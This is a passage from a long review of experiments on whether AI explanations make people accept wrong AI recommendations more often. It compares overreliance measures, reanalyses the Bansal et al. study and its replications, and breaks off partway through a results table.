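# Do AI explanations increase overreliance? The replication record

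## What the claim says and how it is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system proposes an answer, called its recommendation, and a person makes the final decision. For example, a dermatologist looks at a photograph of a mole, sees that a classifier has labelled it malignant, and decides whether to order a biopsy. Loan officers and judges setting bail use similar tools. Many systems add an explanation, meaning anything on the screen that indicates why the system gave that answer, such as highlighted words, similar past cases, or a written rationale.

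Explanations are meant to help people catch an AI's mistakes. A person checks the AI's answers largely because they are sometimes wrong, and a bad reason should be easier to spot than a bad answer. If a classifier calls a hotel review fake and highlights only the words "the" and "lobby", a reader has grounds to overrule it.

People may instead take an explanation as a general sign of competence and accept more of the system's recommendations, including wrong ones. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe both mechanisms but do not predict which would have the larger effect when the advice is wrong. Earlier, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, published at the CHI conference in 2021, reported an experiment on three tasks in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of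 its correctness". Whether that finding has held up depends a good deal on what counts as overreliance, which researchers measure in several ways.

### Counting overreliance

Overreliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recounts the distinction's long history in automation research, where Parasuraman and Riley wrote of "misuse" and "disuse" in 1997. Overreliance and underreliance are behaviours, while trust is an attitude. A clerk in a hurry may follow a system they distrust, so a questionnaire on which people rate their trust in an AI does not test whether explanations increase overreliance.

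The simplest measure uses two rates, the share of right recommendations that people accept (R) and the share of wrong ones that they accept (W). W is the rate of overreliance, and 1 − R is the rate of underreliance. Reliance is perfectly appropriate when R = 1 and W = 0.

W includes cases where people agree with the AI by coincidence. In an invented example, someone judges 100 items with two possible answers each, and the AI is wrong on 20 of them. Alone, this person would have got 12 of those 20 right and 8 wrong. With only two options, those 8 wrong answers are the same as the AI's. After seeing the AI's recommendations, the person keeps all 8 and switches to the AI's wrong answer on 3 of the other 12. They have accepted 11 of 20 wrong recommendations, so W is 55%, although the AI misled them on only 3 items.

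Schemmer and colleagues built a stricter measure around this problem. Participants answer first, then see the recommendation, then give a final answer. The researchers drop every item on which the first answer already matched the AI's, and compute two shares from the rest:

- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the items where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share on which the person ends up right.
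- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the items where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share on which the person switches to the right answer.

Strict overreliance is 1 − RSR. In the invented example it is 3 out of 12, or 25%, which is less than half the plain figure for the same behaviour.

The stricter measure has a price, which is that people must commit to an answer before they see the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real workplaces have no such step, and that people may anchor on their first guess. When they reanalysed an image-classification experiment that compared the two set-ups, they found that answering first lowered both acceptance of the AI's recommendations and final accuracy. Researchers who want to know whether people were right beforehand thus risk changing the thing they are measuring.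 (Answering first is also one of the standard remedies for overreliance, so a study that uses it throughout has in effect built the remedy into every condition.)

Researchers have not settled on a convention for any of this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with behavioural data. Ten used the plain approach, ten used the stricter one, and two used a third scheme that classifies outcomes by whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. When person and AI are both wrong from the start and the person sticks with the answer, the item counts as overreliance under the plain approach but is excluded under the stricter one. The review also gives a formula for overreliance that divides by the number of items on which person and AI first disagreed, including those where the AI was right.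 If the person in the invented case had also disagreed at first with 28 of the 80 right recommendations, that formula would give 3 out of 40, or 7.5%.

So the same decisions yield overreliance of 55%, 25% or 7.5%, depending on the definition. Comparing raw percentages between studies is almost meaningless unless the definitions match. It is safer to compare the change within each study from a group without explanations to a group with them, but the tasks still vary widely, from maze-solving to loan approval. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices and 7 used a simulated AI.

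### Why accuracy can rise along with overreliance

Many studies report only how often the final decisions were correct. For a task with two possible answers, that figure follows from R, W and the accuracy of the AI, p:

accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − W)

The first term covers right recommendations that people accept. The second covers wrong recommendations that people reject, which leaves them with the right answer when there are only two options.

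Suppose explanations raise the acceptance rate for correct advice (R) from 0.85 to 0.90 and for wrong advice (W) from 0.40 to 0.50. These numbers are invented, but Bansal and colleagues described the same pattern, in which people accepted both kinds of advice more often.

| | R | W | Accuracy if p = 0.8 | Accuracy if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.725 |
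| With explanation | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, people's accuracy rises by two percentage points, even though they now accept 50% of the wrong recommendations instead of 40%. With an AI that is right half the time, the same change in behaviour lowers their accuracy by 2.5 points. The change makes no difference to accuracy when the AI is right two thirds of the time (p = 2/3). In general, accuracy improves when p times the rise in R exceeds (1 − p) times the rise in W, so if the AI is accurate enough, people's accuracy can improve even when overreliance increases considerably.

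This matters when interpreting experiments because the experimenter usually chooses p. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier with 86% accuracy but selected reviews so that exactly half of its recommendations were wrong. This is a sensible way to collect enough errors to study, but it means that the effect on accuracy in the laboratory could have the opposite sign from the effect in real use. R and W should carry over to real use better than accuracy does, though not perfectly, since people tend to rely more on a system that they find reliable.

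Schoeffer and colleagues separate the quantity of reliance (how many recommendations a person accepts) from its quality (which ones). For example, suppose an AI is right on seven of ten decisions and a person accepts seven of its recommendations. If those are the seven right ones, the person gets 100% of the decisions right. If they include all three wrong ones, the person gets 40% right. Someone who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones and accepts seven at random will average 58%.

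Opposite behaviour can also produce the same score. Suppose a person accepts half of the recommendations at random and gets 50% right. One intervention cuts acceptance to three in ten, and all three accepted recommendations are right, which is the best possible selection at that rate. The person now scores 60%. Another intervention raises acceptance to nine in ten, and the only recommendation the person rejects is right, which is the worst possible selection at that rate. The person again scores 60%.

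If a person can't tell right advice from wrong, their expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of advice they accept, as long as the AI is right more than half the time. Anything that makes people accept more advice will then appear to help them. Such a person can even seem to achieve complementary performance, where human and AI together do better than either alone. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person who accepts seven of ten recommendations at random has an 18% chance of outscoring the AI by luck.

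They say a person over-relies on an AI when the share of its recommendations the person accepts exceeds the AI's accuracy. In the table's first row, the AI is 80% accurate (p = 0.8) and people accept 76% of its recommendations. By this definition people under-rely on the AI, even though they accept 40% of its wrong answers.

### Willingness and discrimination

People might accept more wrong advice because they become worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, or because they accept recommendations more readily even though they can tell them apart as well as before. Signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for judgements under uncertainty, can separate these two explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to spotting faulty AI outputs, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*,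 applied it quantitatively to a set of existing experiments.

The model goes like this. Each recommendation leaves the person with some impression of how sound it looks. Right recommendations look sounder on average, but the impressions are noisy and the two bell curves overlap. The person accepts whenever the impression clears a personal threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

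d′ = z(R) − z(W)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.85) is about 1.04. A d′ of zero means people accept right and wrong advice equally often. The response bias, c = −½ [z(R) + z(W)], describes the threshold for accepting advice, and a negative value means people lean towards accepting it.

In the worked example, d′ barely changes, from 1.29 to 1.28, so people stayed about as good at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. The bias moves from −0.39 to −0.64, which means they became more willing to accept advice. The most natural reading of the 2021 claim is also that explanations shift the threshold for acceptance. This is a milder criticism than saying that explanations cloud people's judgement, though an accepted misdiagnosis harms the patient in either case.

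This result depends on the model's assumption that both curves are normal and equally wide. In the same example, the simple gap between R and W shrinks from 45 points to 40, so a reader who used that gap instead would conclude that discrimination had worsened.

An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows why the two rates should be read together. They asked 200 people to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Half saw only the AI's recommendation, and half also saw highlights on the words that had counted most towards it. RAIR was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. RSR was 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them, which was not a significant difference. Without highlights, then, people switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the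 high RSR in this group as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates show that people were reluctant to switch in general and barely distinguished right advice from wrong.

With highlights, the two switching rates were 39% and 31%, which looks like an improvement. The paper argues that extra acceptance alone cannot explain this, since RSR would then have fallen significantly. That inference is weak because RSR did fall, and an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect a drop twice as large.

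Weak discrimination also appears in other studies. Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues estimate that when the AI's answer differed from their own, people adopted it in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. Four of the datasets, including data from the 2021 experiment, had conditions with explanations, and these showed no clear overall pattern in discrimination or bias. Some participants, including those in the 2021 experiment, never gave a first answer, so Berger and colleagues had to infer it from a separate group that worked without AI, which makes those estimates rougher.

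### What a fair test needs

Testing the claim requires a recommendation-only baseline, meaning a group that sees the AI's answer but no explanation. If the explanation group also sees the AI's confidence, the baseline group should too. Comparing people who get explained advice with people who have no AI mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the recommendation. If people score 70% unaided, 80% with recommendations alone and 82% with explanations added, the explanations account for two points of the twelve-point gain. Measuring overreliance requires the same baseline, because the recommendation alone will lead some people to wrong answers.

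Studies also have to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Overall acceptance could rise because people took more good advice, more bad advice or both, and the table above shows that accuracy is a poor guide to which happened. The original claim predicts that both R and W rise over the baseline. A fall in W would contradict it. A rise in R with no change in W would also count against it, but only if the difference between the two effects is itself statistically significant. It is not enough for one change to be significant and the other not.

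*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) includes that last check. In its experiment, explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 percentage points when people saw a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when they saw the advice broken down by type of input. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as a sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

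A direct replication repeats a study with the same task, materials and analysis to check whether the original result was a fluke. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different task, interface or population. If it agrees with the original, that is evidence that the claim applies more widely. If it disagrees, either the first result was wrong or it depends on something the second study changed. Most follow-ups to the 2021 experiment are conceptual replications. Some of them change the measure of overreliance along with the task, so a lower figure may only reflect a stricter measure.

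## The 2021 experiment that set out the finding

By 2020 several studies had reported that people decide more accurately when an AI explains its recommendations. But Bansal and colleagues noticed that in all eight results they tabulated, the AI would have done better alone, so participants would have done best by agreeing with every recommendation. In one of these, a 2019 experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone 87%.

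Bansal and colleagues wanted a setting where people wouldn't benefit from blindly agreeing with the AI, so they measured people's unaided accuracy and then picked items on which the AI was about equally accurate.

| Task | Items | Unaided accuracy in pilots | AI accuracy | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 87% | 84% | 8 |
| Book reviews | 50 | 85% | 84% | 8 |
| Law-school admission questions | 20 | 67% | 65% | 7 |

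### How the experiment worked

The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In the two review tasks, they judged whether a review was positive or negative. In the third task, they answered four-option logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test.

One group worked alone. The baseline group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups saw both of these plus an explanation, which came in three forms:

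- **Top answer:** the case for the answer the AI recommended. For reviews, this meant highlighting the words that had counted most towards it.
- **Top two answers:** the same, plus the case for the runner-up. For reviews, a second colour marked the words pointing the other way.
- **Adaptive:** the top answer alone when the AI was confident, and the top two when it was not. In the review tasks the cut-off was the median confidence, about 89%.

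The highlighted words came from LIME, a method that estimates how much each word influenced the classifier. In an extra version of the adaptive condition, one of the researchers picked the phrases by hand to see whether better explanations would help more.

No software at the time could explain the admission questions sensibly, so people wrote all of those explanations. A researcher condensed the correct answer's explanation from a test-preparation book, then wrote a supporting argument in the same tone for each of the other options. When the AI was wrong, participants therefore read an argument that a human had written to make a wrong answer sound right. This is a fair test of whether a good argument can mislead people, but it is less clear whether it shows how an AI's own reasons would affect them.

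Everyone in a task saw the same items in the same order and learned after each one whether they were right. Reviewers earned five cents per correct answer, plus 50 cents for passing 90% accuracy or a dollar for passing 95%. Someone who always copied the AI would score 84% and miss both bonuses. The bonuses discouraged copying less on the admission questions, where they started at 30% accuracy and copying the AI was enough to earn the second of three.

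The 1,626 participants were 566 recruits for beer reviews, 552 for book reviews and 508 for admission questions. In the review tasks, 84% of recruits passed the screening test and quality checks, which left 93 to 101 people per group. For the admission questions, Bansal and colleagues report that 35% of the 508 passed and that each group had 100 people, but 35% of 508 is only 178, too few for even two groups. The 508 may be the number who finished.

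### What people did with the explanations

Adding explanations to the AI's recommendations did not make people more accurate. On beer reviews, average accuracy was 0.82 for people working alone, 0.89 for people who saw the recommendation with its confidence (the baseline), and 0.88 for people who also saw an explanation of the top answer. The difference between the last two groups was not significant (p = .24), nor was it for book reviews (p = .22) or the admission questions (p = .64). Explaining the top two answers did no better than explaining one, and the adaptive version did not beat the baseline either. Hand-picked highlights did not significantly improve on LIME's, although more people called them useful (53% against 38% on beer reviews).

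The baseline was hard to beat because it outperformed both the unaided group and the AI alone on all three tasks, and the confidence score already showed people where the AI was likely to be wrong. In each review task, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews above the cut-off and 18 of the 25 below it.

The claim about overreliance comes from splitting the results by whether the AI was right. When the AI was right, people who saw an explanation of its top answer were more accurate than the baseline group. When it was wrong, they were less accurate on beer reviews and admission questions, but 5% more accurate on book reviews. The abstract's phrase "regardless of its correctness" therefore holds for two of the three tasks.

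Overall accuracy can hide such a split. Each review task had 42 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones, so a one-point gain in accuracy on the right ones makes up for a five-point loss on the wrong ones.

The split is easier to interpret for reviews than for admission questions. Reviews have two possible answers, so lower accuracy when the AI is wrong means that people accepted more of its wrong recommendations. Admission questions have four, so a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one, which makes a drop in accuracy only indirect evidence of overreliance.

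Participants' accounts suggest that few used explanations to catch mistakes. Bansal and colleagues coded 409 written descriptions of how people had worked with the AI. Among people who had seen explanations, 138 mentioned using them, but only 17 mentioned checking the AI's reasoning. Twenty-nine said the highlights had helped them skim.

### The book-review exception

Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews. Because participants got feedback after every review, they may have seen the AI fail on easy cases and learned to discount it. Participants' written descriptions fit this explanation. In the book-review task, 30% said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for admission questions. One participant wrote that they tried to take the AI's advice at first but "stopped after I got 2 incorrect answers".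 Bansal and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation and note that other differences between the tasks could matter.

The wariness explanation has two problems. First, people in the baseline group saw the same mistakes and feedback, so they had the same reasons to become wary. Second, general wariness could explain why explanations did no harm on book reviews, but not why people did better with them. To improve people's performance, the highlights would have to make the mistakes more obvious, as designers hope explanations will. Later experiments with mazes tested more directly whether explanations help when they make a mistake easy to check.

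The idea that the AI's book-review mistakes were unusually easy for people to spot is also hard to reconcile with a later passage in the same paper. There, Bansal and colleagues write that the AI's errors overlapped with people's errors much more on book reviews than on the other tasks, and they use this to explain why the AI's help added so little on book reviews.

### How strong the evidence was

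Bansal and colleagues report significance tests for overall accuracy, which explanations did not improve. They also graph accuracy separately for correct and wrong recommendations, with confidence intervals, but they do not test whether explanations changed accuracy on wrong recommendations or whether book reviews differed from the other two tasks. The experiment's best-known result is therefore a pattern in this graph that they did not formally test.

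The small number of wrong recommendations is a bigger limitation. In a review task, about 100 people per group each saw the same 8 wrong recommendations, so each group's roughly 800 decisions on wrong advice covered only 8 reviews. Adding participants would show more precisely how people respond to those reviews, but not much about how they would respond to others.

A single review with a strikingly misleading or silly highlight could change the average substantially. If explanations changed accuracy on that review by 40 points and had no effect on the other seven, the average would move by 5 points.

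Suppose, as an invented example, that explanations raise acceptance of wrong recommendations by 5 points on average, but the effect varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average over 8 items then has a standard error of 15/√8, or about 5 points, however many people take part. About one in six such sets of items would show explanations *reducing* overreliance. Across three tasks with 8, 8 and 7 wrong recommendations, the chance that at least one task would show a reduction is a little under half, so on these assumptions the choice of items alone could explain the book-review exception.

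The same reasoning weakens the evidence from the two tasks that fit the claim. If explanations had no average effect, at least two of three tasks would still show an increase in overreliance by chance half the time. The evidence from beer reviews is somewhat stronger, because Bansal and colleagues had seen the same pattern in an earlier pilot on beer reviews. The pilot had 50 people per group and used a simpler classifier, which presumably made different mistakes.

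The fixed order adds to the problem. People adjusted to the AI as they went, so an obvious AI mistake early on could have made everyone in a task more cautious on later items. Shuffling the reviews for each participant would have averaged this out. A stronger design would also draw a fresh sample of items for each person and treat both people and items as random effects in the analysis.

### Two later looks at the admission questions

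*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses the admission-question data. It compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information. It divides the participants' shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from accepting too many or too few recommendations overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from accepting the wrong ones.

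In every group, including the one without explanations, people accepted more recommendations than the ideal decision-maker would have. This lowered their scores very little. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. Making people more sceptical of every recommendation would therefore hardly have improved their scores, because they needed help telling which ones to doubt. The size of the shortfall should be treated with some caution, since the main analysis lets the ideal decision-maker learn from the same data it is scored on, but a more conservative version of the benchmark led to the same conclusions.

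Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, came closer to repeating the experiment. They gave people ten LSAT questions and reused the expert-written explanations from 2021. This time the AI was wrong on 4 of the 10 questions, and the baseline group saw the AI's answer without a confidence score. When the AI was wrong, people found the correct answer 36.2% of the time with expert explanations and 27.5% of the time without them. When the AI was right, people agreed with it 68.3% of the time with explanations and 62.5% of the time without them.

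Both differences favour explanations, and the one on wrong recommendations goes against the 2021 result. But each group had only 20 people, who all answered the same four questions with wrong recommendations, so the gap between 36.2% and 27.5% is only seven decisions out of 80. This difference doesn't support the original finding, but it is too small to overturn it.

### Other experiments from the same years

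Three other teams ran comparable experiments at about the same time. None found that explanations improved decisions, but only one found that people became worse at correcting the AI's mistakes.

The smallest study was Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Participants predicted whether a person in census data earned more than $50,000 a year, saw the AI's prediction, and then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Bar charts showing how much each attribute contributed to the AI's prediction did not change how often people switched to its answer (p = .66) or improve accuracy. Showing the AI's confidence score did increase switching, mainly when the score was very high.

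Only nine people saw the bar charts, however, so even a large increase in overreliance could have gone unnoticed. The researchers recruited these nine for a second experiment and compared them with groups from the first, so people were not randomly assigned to see an explanation. They also split the results by the AI's confidence rather than by whether it was right.

Lai and Tan reported that explanations increased both trust and accuracy in their hotel-review experiment. Zhang and colleagues point out that people had become more willing to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and that accuracy rose because the AI was much better at the task than they were. Bansal and colleagues later described the same pattern. According to the summary in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Lai and Tan also found that people accepted the AI's recommendation more often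 when random words were highlighted than when they saw the recommendation alone. Random highlights carry no information about whether the AI is right, so any effect they have must come from the mere appearance of a reason.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, a 2021 conference paper by Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, offers better evidence against the claim. The researchers randomly assigned 300 people to one of two tasks, predicting income from census data or predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Within each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a short rule listing the attributes that determined it. Participants got feedback after each decision, as in the 2021 experiment that set out the finding.

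People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations did not significantly change how often people followed it (p = .62), and the experiment found no sign that their effect depended on whether the AI was right. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two AI groups in either task. In the income task, people who saw explanations clearly outperformed people working alone, so without the prediction-only group, explanations would have appeared to help.

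This experiment also avoids the problem of few wrong items. Alufaisan and colleagues drew a new random sample of 50 cases for every participant, so the AI's mistakes varied from person to person and one or two peculiar cases could not have driven the result. The AI's accuracy averaged 84% on income and 69% on reoffending. The result counts against a large effect. But they planned the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed an increase in overreliance of a few points, which is all that the 2021 experiment would lead one to expect.

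The one study that did find harm, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), was much larger. Its four preregistered experiments had 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw how the model calculated it, for example by adding $350,000 for every bathroom. Both groups saw the same predictions.

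The test of overreliance used apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's workings corrected its price for a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment less than people who could not (p = .003). The second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical US levels, had the same result. Neither experiment showed a significant difference for a less extreme apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

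The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. It came back in the fourth, but a warning that an apartment had an unusual layout removed most or all of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably overloaded people and distracted them from the unusual layout, rather than persuading them.

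Their results on ordinary apartments fit that reading. People who saw the workings of the simplest model followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of a more complex one. If explanations had made people more willing to accept advice, they should have followed the model more closely on ordinary apartments too. In terms of signal detection theory, their pattern looks like a loss of discrimination, whereas the 2021 pattern looks like a shift in the threshold for accepting advice. Both studies found that explanations can lead people to miss an AI's mistakes, but neither replicates the other's account of why.

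The apartment experiments had even fewer items where the AI was wrong than the 2021 study. Each of the four experiments used two unusual apartments, and the same three-bathroom apartment appeared in all four. Thousands of people took part, but the evidence on missed mistakes comes from three apartments, two of which the researchers invented.

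## Task difficulty and the cost of checking

In most of the experiments described so far, checking the AI's explanation took about as much work as doing the task. To judge an argument for one answer to a law-school admission question, for example, a person has to read the passage and think the question through. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that this was why explanations had failed to help. They built a task in which checking could be much quicker than solving. Explanations then led people to accept fewer wrong recommendations, which is the best-known result against the 2021 claim.

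### Solving, checking or accepting

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice, though not always a conscious one, whereas many researchers attribute it to cognitive biases or misplaced trust. Borrowing from economic research on mental effort, they assume that a person who gets a recommendation can solve the problem alone, check the recommendation, or accept it unchecked. Each option takes some effort and time and has some chance of producing a right answer. People tend to choose the one that seems to best balance the effort and time against that chance.

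An invented example shows how the account works, since the paper gives no formula. Suppose a person gains 10 points for a right answer and loses points for effort, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked takes no effort and earns 8 points on average. Solving the problem alone earns 10 points minus the effort. Checking the AI's answer earns 10 points minus the effort of checking and, in the 20% of cases where the check exposes a mistake, minus the effort of solving the problem.

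| | Effort to solve | Effort to check | Return from solving | Return from checking | Return from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, clear explanation | 1 | 1 | 9 | 8.8 | 8 |
| Hard maze, clear explanation | 6 | 0.5 | 4 | 8.3 | 8 |
| Hard maze, laborious explanation | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6.8 | 8 |

In the easy maze, people do best by solving it themselves, so an explanation changes nothing. In the hard maze, people without an explanation can check the AI's answer only by solving the maze, so they will accept the answer instead. An explanation makes checking worthwhile only if it is easy to follow. The reward for a right answer also affects reliance. If it were 50 points, solving the hard maze alone would return 44 points and accepting the AI's answer only 40, so people should rely on the AI less even without an explanation.

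By the same arithmetic, if the AI is right 95% of the time, accepting its answer in the hard maze earns 9.5 points on average, while checking a clear explanation earns 9.2. On this account, people stop reading even good explanations once the AI is accurate enough, and so miss its few remaining mistakes. The maze studies did not test this, because they kept the AI's accuracy at or near 80%.

### The five maze studies

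Participants came from Prolific, an online research recruitment site, and had to find the true exit of each maze from four options. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved without AI in pilot studies. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10 squares (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard).

The main form of explanation was a highlighted line from the start to the recommended exit. The line followed a legal route when the AI was right and ran through a wall when it was wrong, so anyone who traced it could see a mistake without knowing the correct exit.

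People practised with feedback, first alone and then with the AI, but got none in the main phase. Vasconcelos and colleagues also left out anything they thought might affect trust. For instance, they did not disclose the AI's accuracy, and they called its answers "suggestions".

| Study | Participants | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze difficulty, and whether people saw the highlighted line | The line reduced overreliance in hard mazes but not detectably in easy or medium ones |
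| 2 | 170 new, 170 from study 1 | Highlighted line or written directions | Less overreliance with the line, in medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | 31 new, 255 from studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the explanation made a mistake | No overreliance at all with the most obvious version |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | The pay people would give up for an explanation | People gave up more in harder mazes and for clearer explanations |

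The paper's total of 731 counts each person once. The first three of the five studies share data, so they are less independent of one another than separate studies would be.

Study 1 had 85 people in each combination of difficulty and explanation. The reported effects appear to be on a log-odds scale, since one interval runs up to 154 and could not be in percentage points. In hard mazes, the highlighted line lowered overreliance by 1.74, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 0.89 to 2.76. On that scale, a reduction of 1.74 would lower a person's chance of accepting a wrong answer from 50% to about 15%.

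In easy mazes the estimated reduction was 0.16, with an interval from −1.68 to 2.17. Vasconcelos and colleagues count this as confirmation that explanations make no difference to easy tasks. But the interval includes the effect they found in hard mazes, so it is weak evidence that the effect is different in easy ones. There was also little overreliance to reduce. They used only easy mazes that all six pilot testers had solved unaided, and the odds of accepting a wrong answer without an explanation were roughly 50 times lower in easy mazes than in medium ones. If people accepted 30% of wrong recommendations in medium mazes, they accepted fewer than 1% in easy ones. In medium mazes the estimated reduction was 0.92, with an interval from −0.31 to 2.08, which suggests a reduction but doesn't establish one.

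The hard-maze result is much better supported. The highlighted line reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also made people's final answers more accurate. The AI was right four times out of five, so if people had only become more reluctant to follow it in general, their answers would have become less accurate. They must have become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

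Study 4 repeated the comparison in hard mazes with 114 new people and found an even larger reduction of 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36). Studies in this literature rarely come closer to a direct replication, although the same team ran it. The larger bonus reduced overreliance by 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46), less than the explanation did, even though 50 cents a maze is large relative to a base payment of $4.

### Easier and harder explanations

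Study 2 replaced the highlighted line with written directions (such as "left, left, up, right"), which contain the same information but take far longer to follow. People who got the directions accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the line, by 1.63 on the same scale in both medium and hard mazes. They accepted about as many as people who had no explanation.

That last comparison is relevant to the 2021 finding. If people take any explanation as a sign of competence, they should have accepted more wrong answers when shown a long, precise list of directions that few would bother to trace, but they did not. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues had designed the interface to keep trust from affecting people's answers, so their study was poorly suited to detecting such an effect.

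In study 3, Vasconcelos and colleagues made mistakes harder to miss. Sixteen people saw a line that stopped where it hit a wall, and 15 saw a line that turned blue beyond the wall. The blue version reduced overreliance to zero, but those 15 people saw only three wrong recommendations each, for a total of 45 relevant decisions. They were also recruited separately, not randomly assigned from a pool covering all the versions. The blue line is barely an explanation, since it appeared only when the AI was wrong and so worked as an error alarm. A system that can detect that its route crosses a wall could avoid recommending that route.

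Study 5 measured how much people would pay for explanations. They chose between doing a maze with the recommendation alone for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. The offer for the second option started at 50 and moved up or down with each choice, to find the point where people valued the two options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted line in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for the line than for written directions. These values are rough because, under the updating rule as printed, the offer can rise again after someone has accepted a lower one. In medium mazes, 19 credits were worth just under two cents.

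The study shows that people value explanations more when the explanations save them more work. It did not measure whether anyone weighs the pros and cons when deciding to accept a particular answer, so it does not prove the paper's claim that people make a strategic decision to overrely.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises the five studies as showing that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving. This is a fair summary of the theory, but the data fit it less well. Tracing a line through a 25 × 25 maze is surely quicker than solving it, yet the benefit of explanations in that task was uncertain. Easier checking may be necessary but not sufficient. The results were also sensitive to presentation. In pilots, small changes such as adding a progress bar, naming the AI or stating its accuracy altered how people behaved.

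Vasconcelos and colleagues apply their account to the 2021 experiment too. They suggest that the review tasks were too easy for explanations to save any effort, and that the arguments for the admission questions were too laborious to check. This would explain why explanations failed to reduce overreliance, but not why they increased it, as Bansal and colleagues reported for two of their three tasks. An explanation that nobody finds worth checking should leave reliance unchanged. Accounting for an increase requires a further assumption, such as that explanations make the AI seem more accurate and checking therefore less worthwhile.

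### When a hard decision is an ambiguous one

A year later, another experiment appeared to find the opposite pattern. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people with degrees to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. This was a different team from the one that ran the 2020 income-prediction study. 103 participants saw only the AI's recommendation, and the other 97 also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against it. The highlights came from LIME, the method used for the 2021 review tasks, so this experiment is much more similar to the original than the maze tasks are.

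The analysis rests on 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. Each participant classified nine of them without help and five with the AI, alongside 14 others on which the AI was right. Zhang and colleagues used the unaided answers to score how hard each decision was:

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who gave the most common answer, and 0.2 is its minimum with five options. The score d is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if answers are spread evenly over the five professions. A biography on which 60% agree scores 0.5. Because the score measures disagreement, a biography counts as easy if nearly everyone gives the same wrong answer.

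In the team's fitted model, highlights reduced acceptance of wrong recommendations on the easiest biographies, but this benefit shrank as difficulty rose and vanished at a difficulty score of about 0.5. The dependence on difficulty was statistically significant (p = .039). The team had expected highlights to make no difference to easy decisions and to increase overreliance on hard ones. The percentages below are for a typical participant, converted from the team's estimates for three bands of difficulty.

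| Biographies | Chose the AI's wrong answer without seeing it | Recommendation only | With highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
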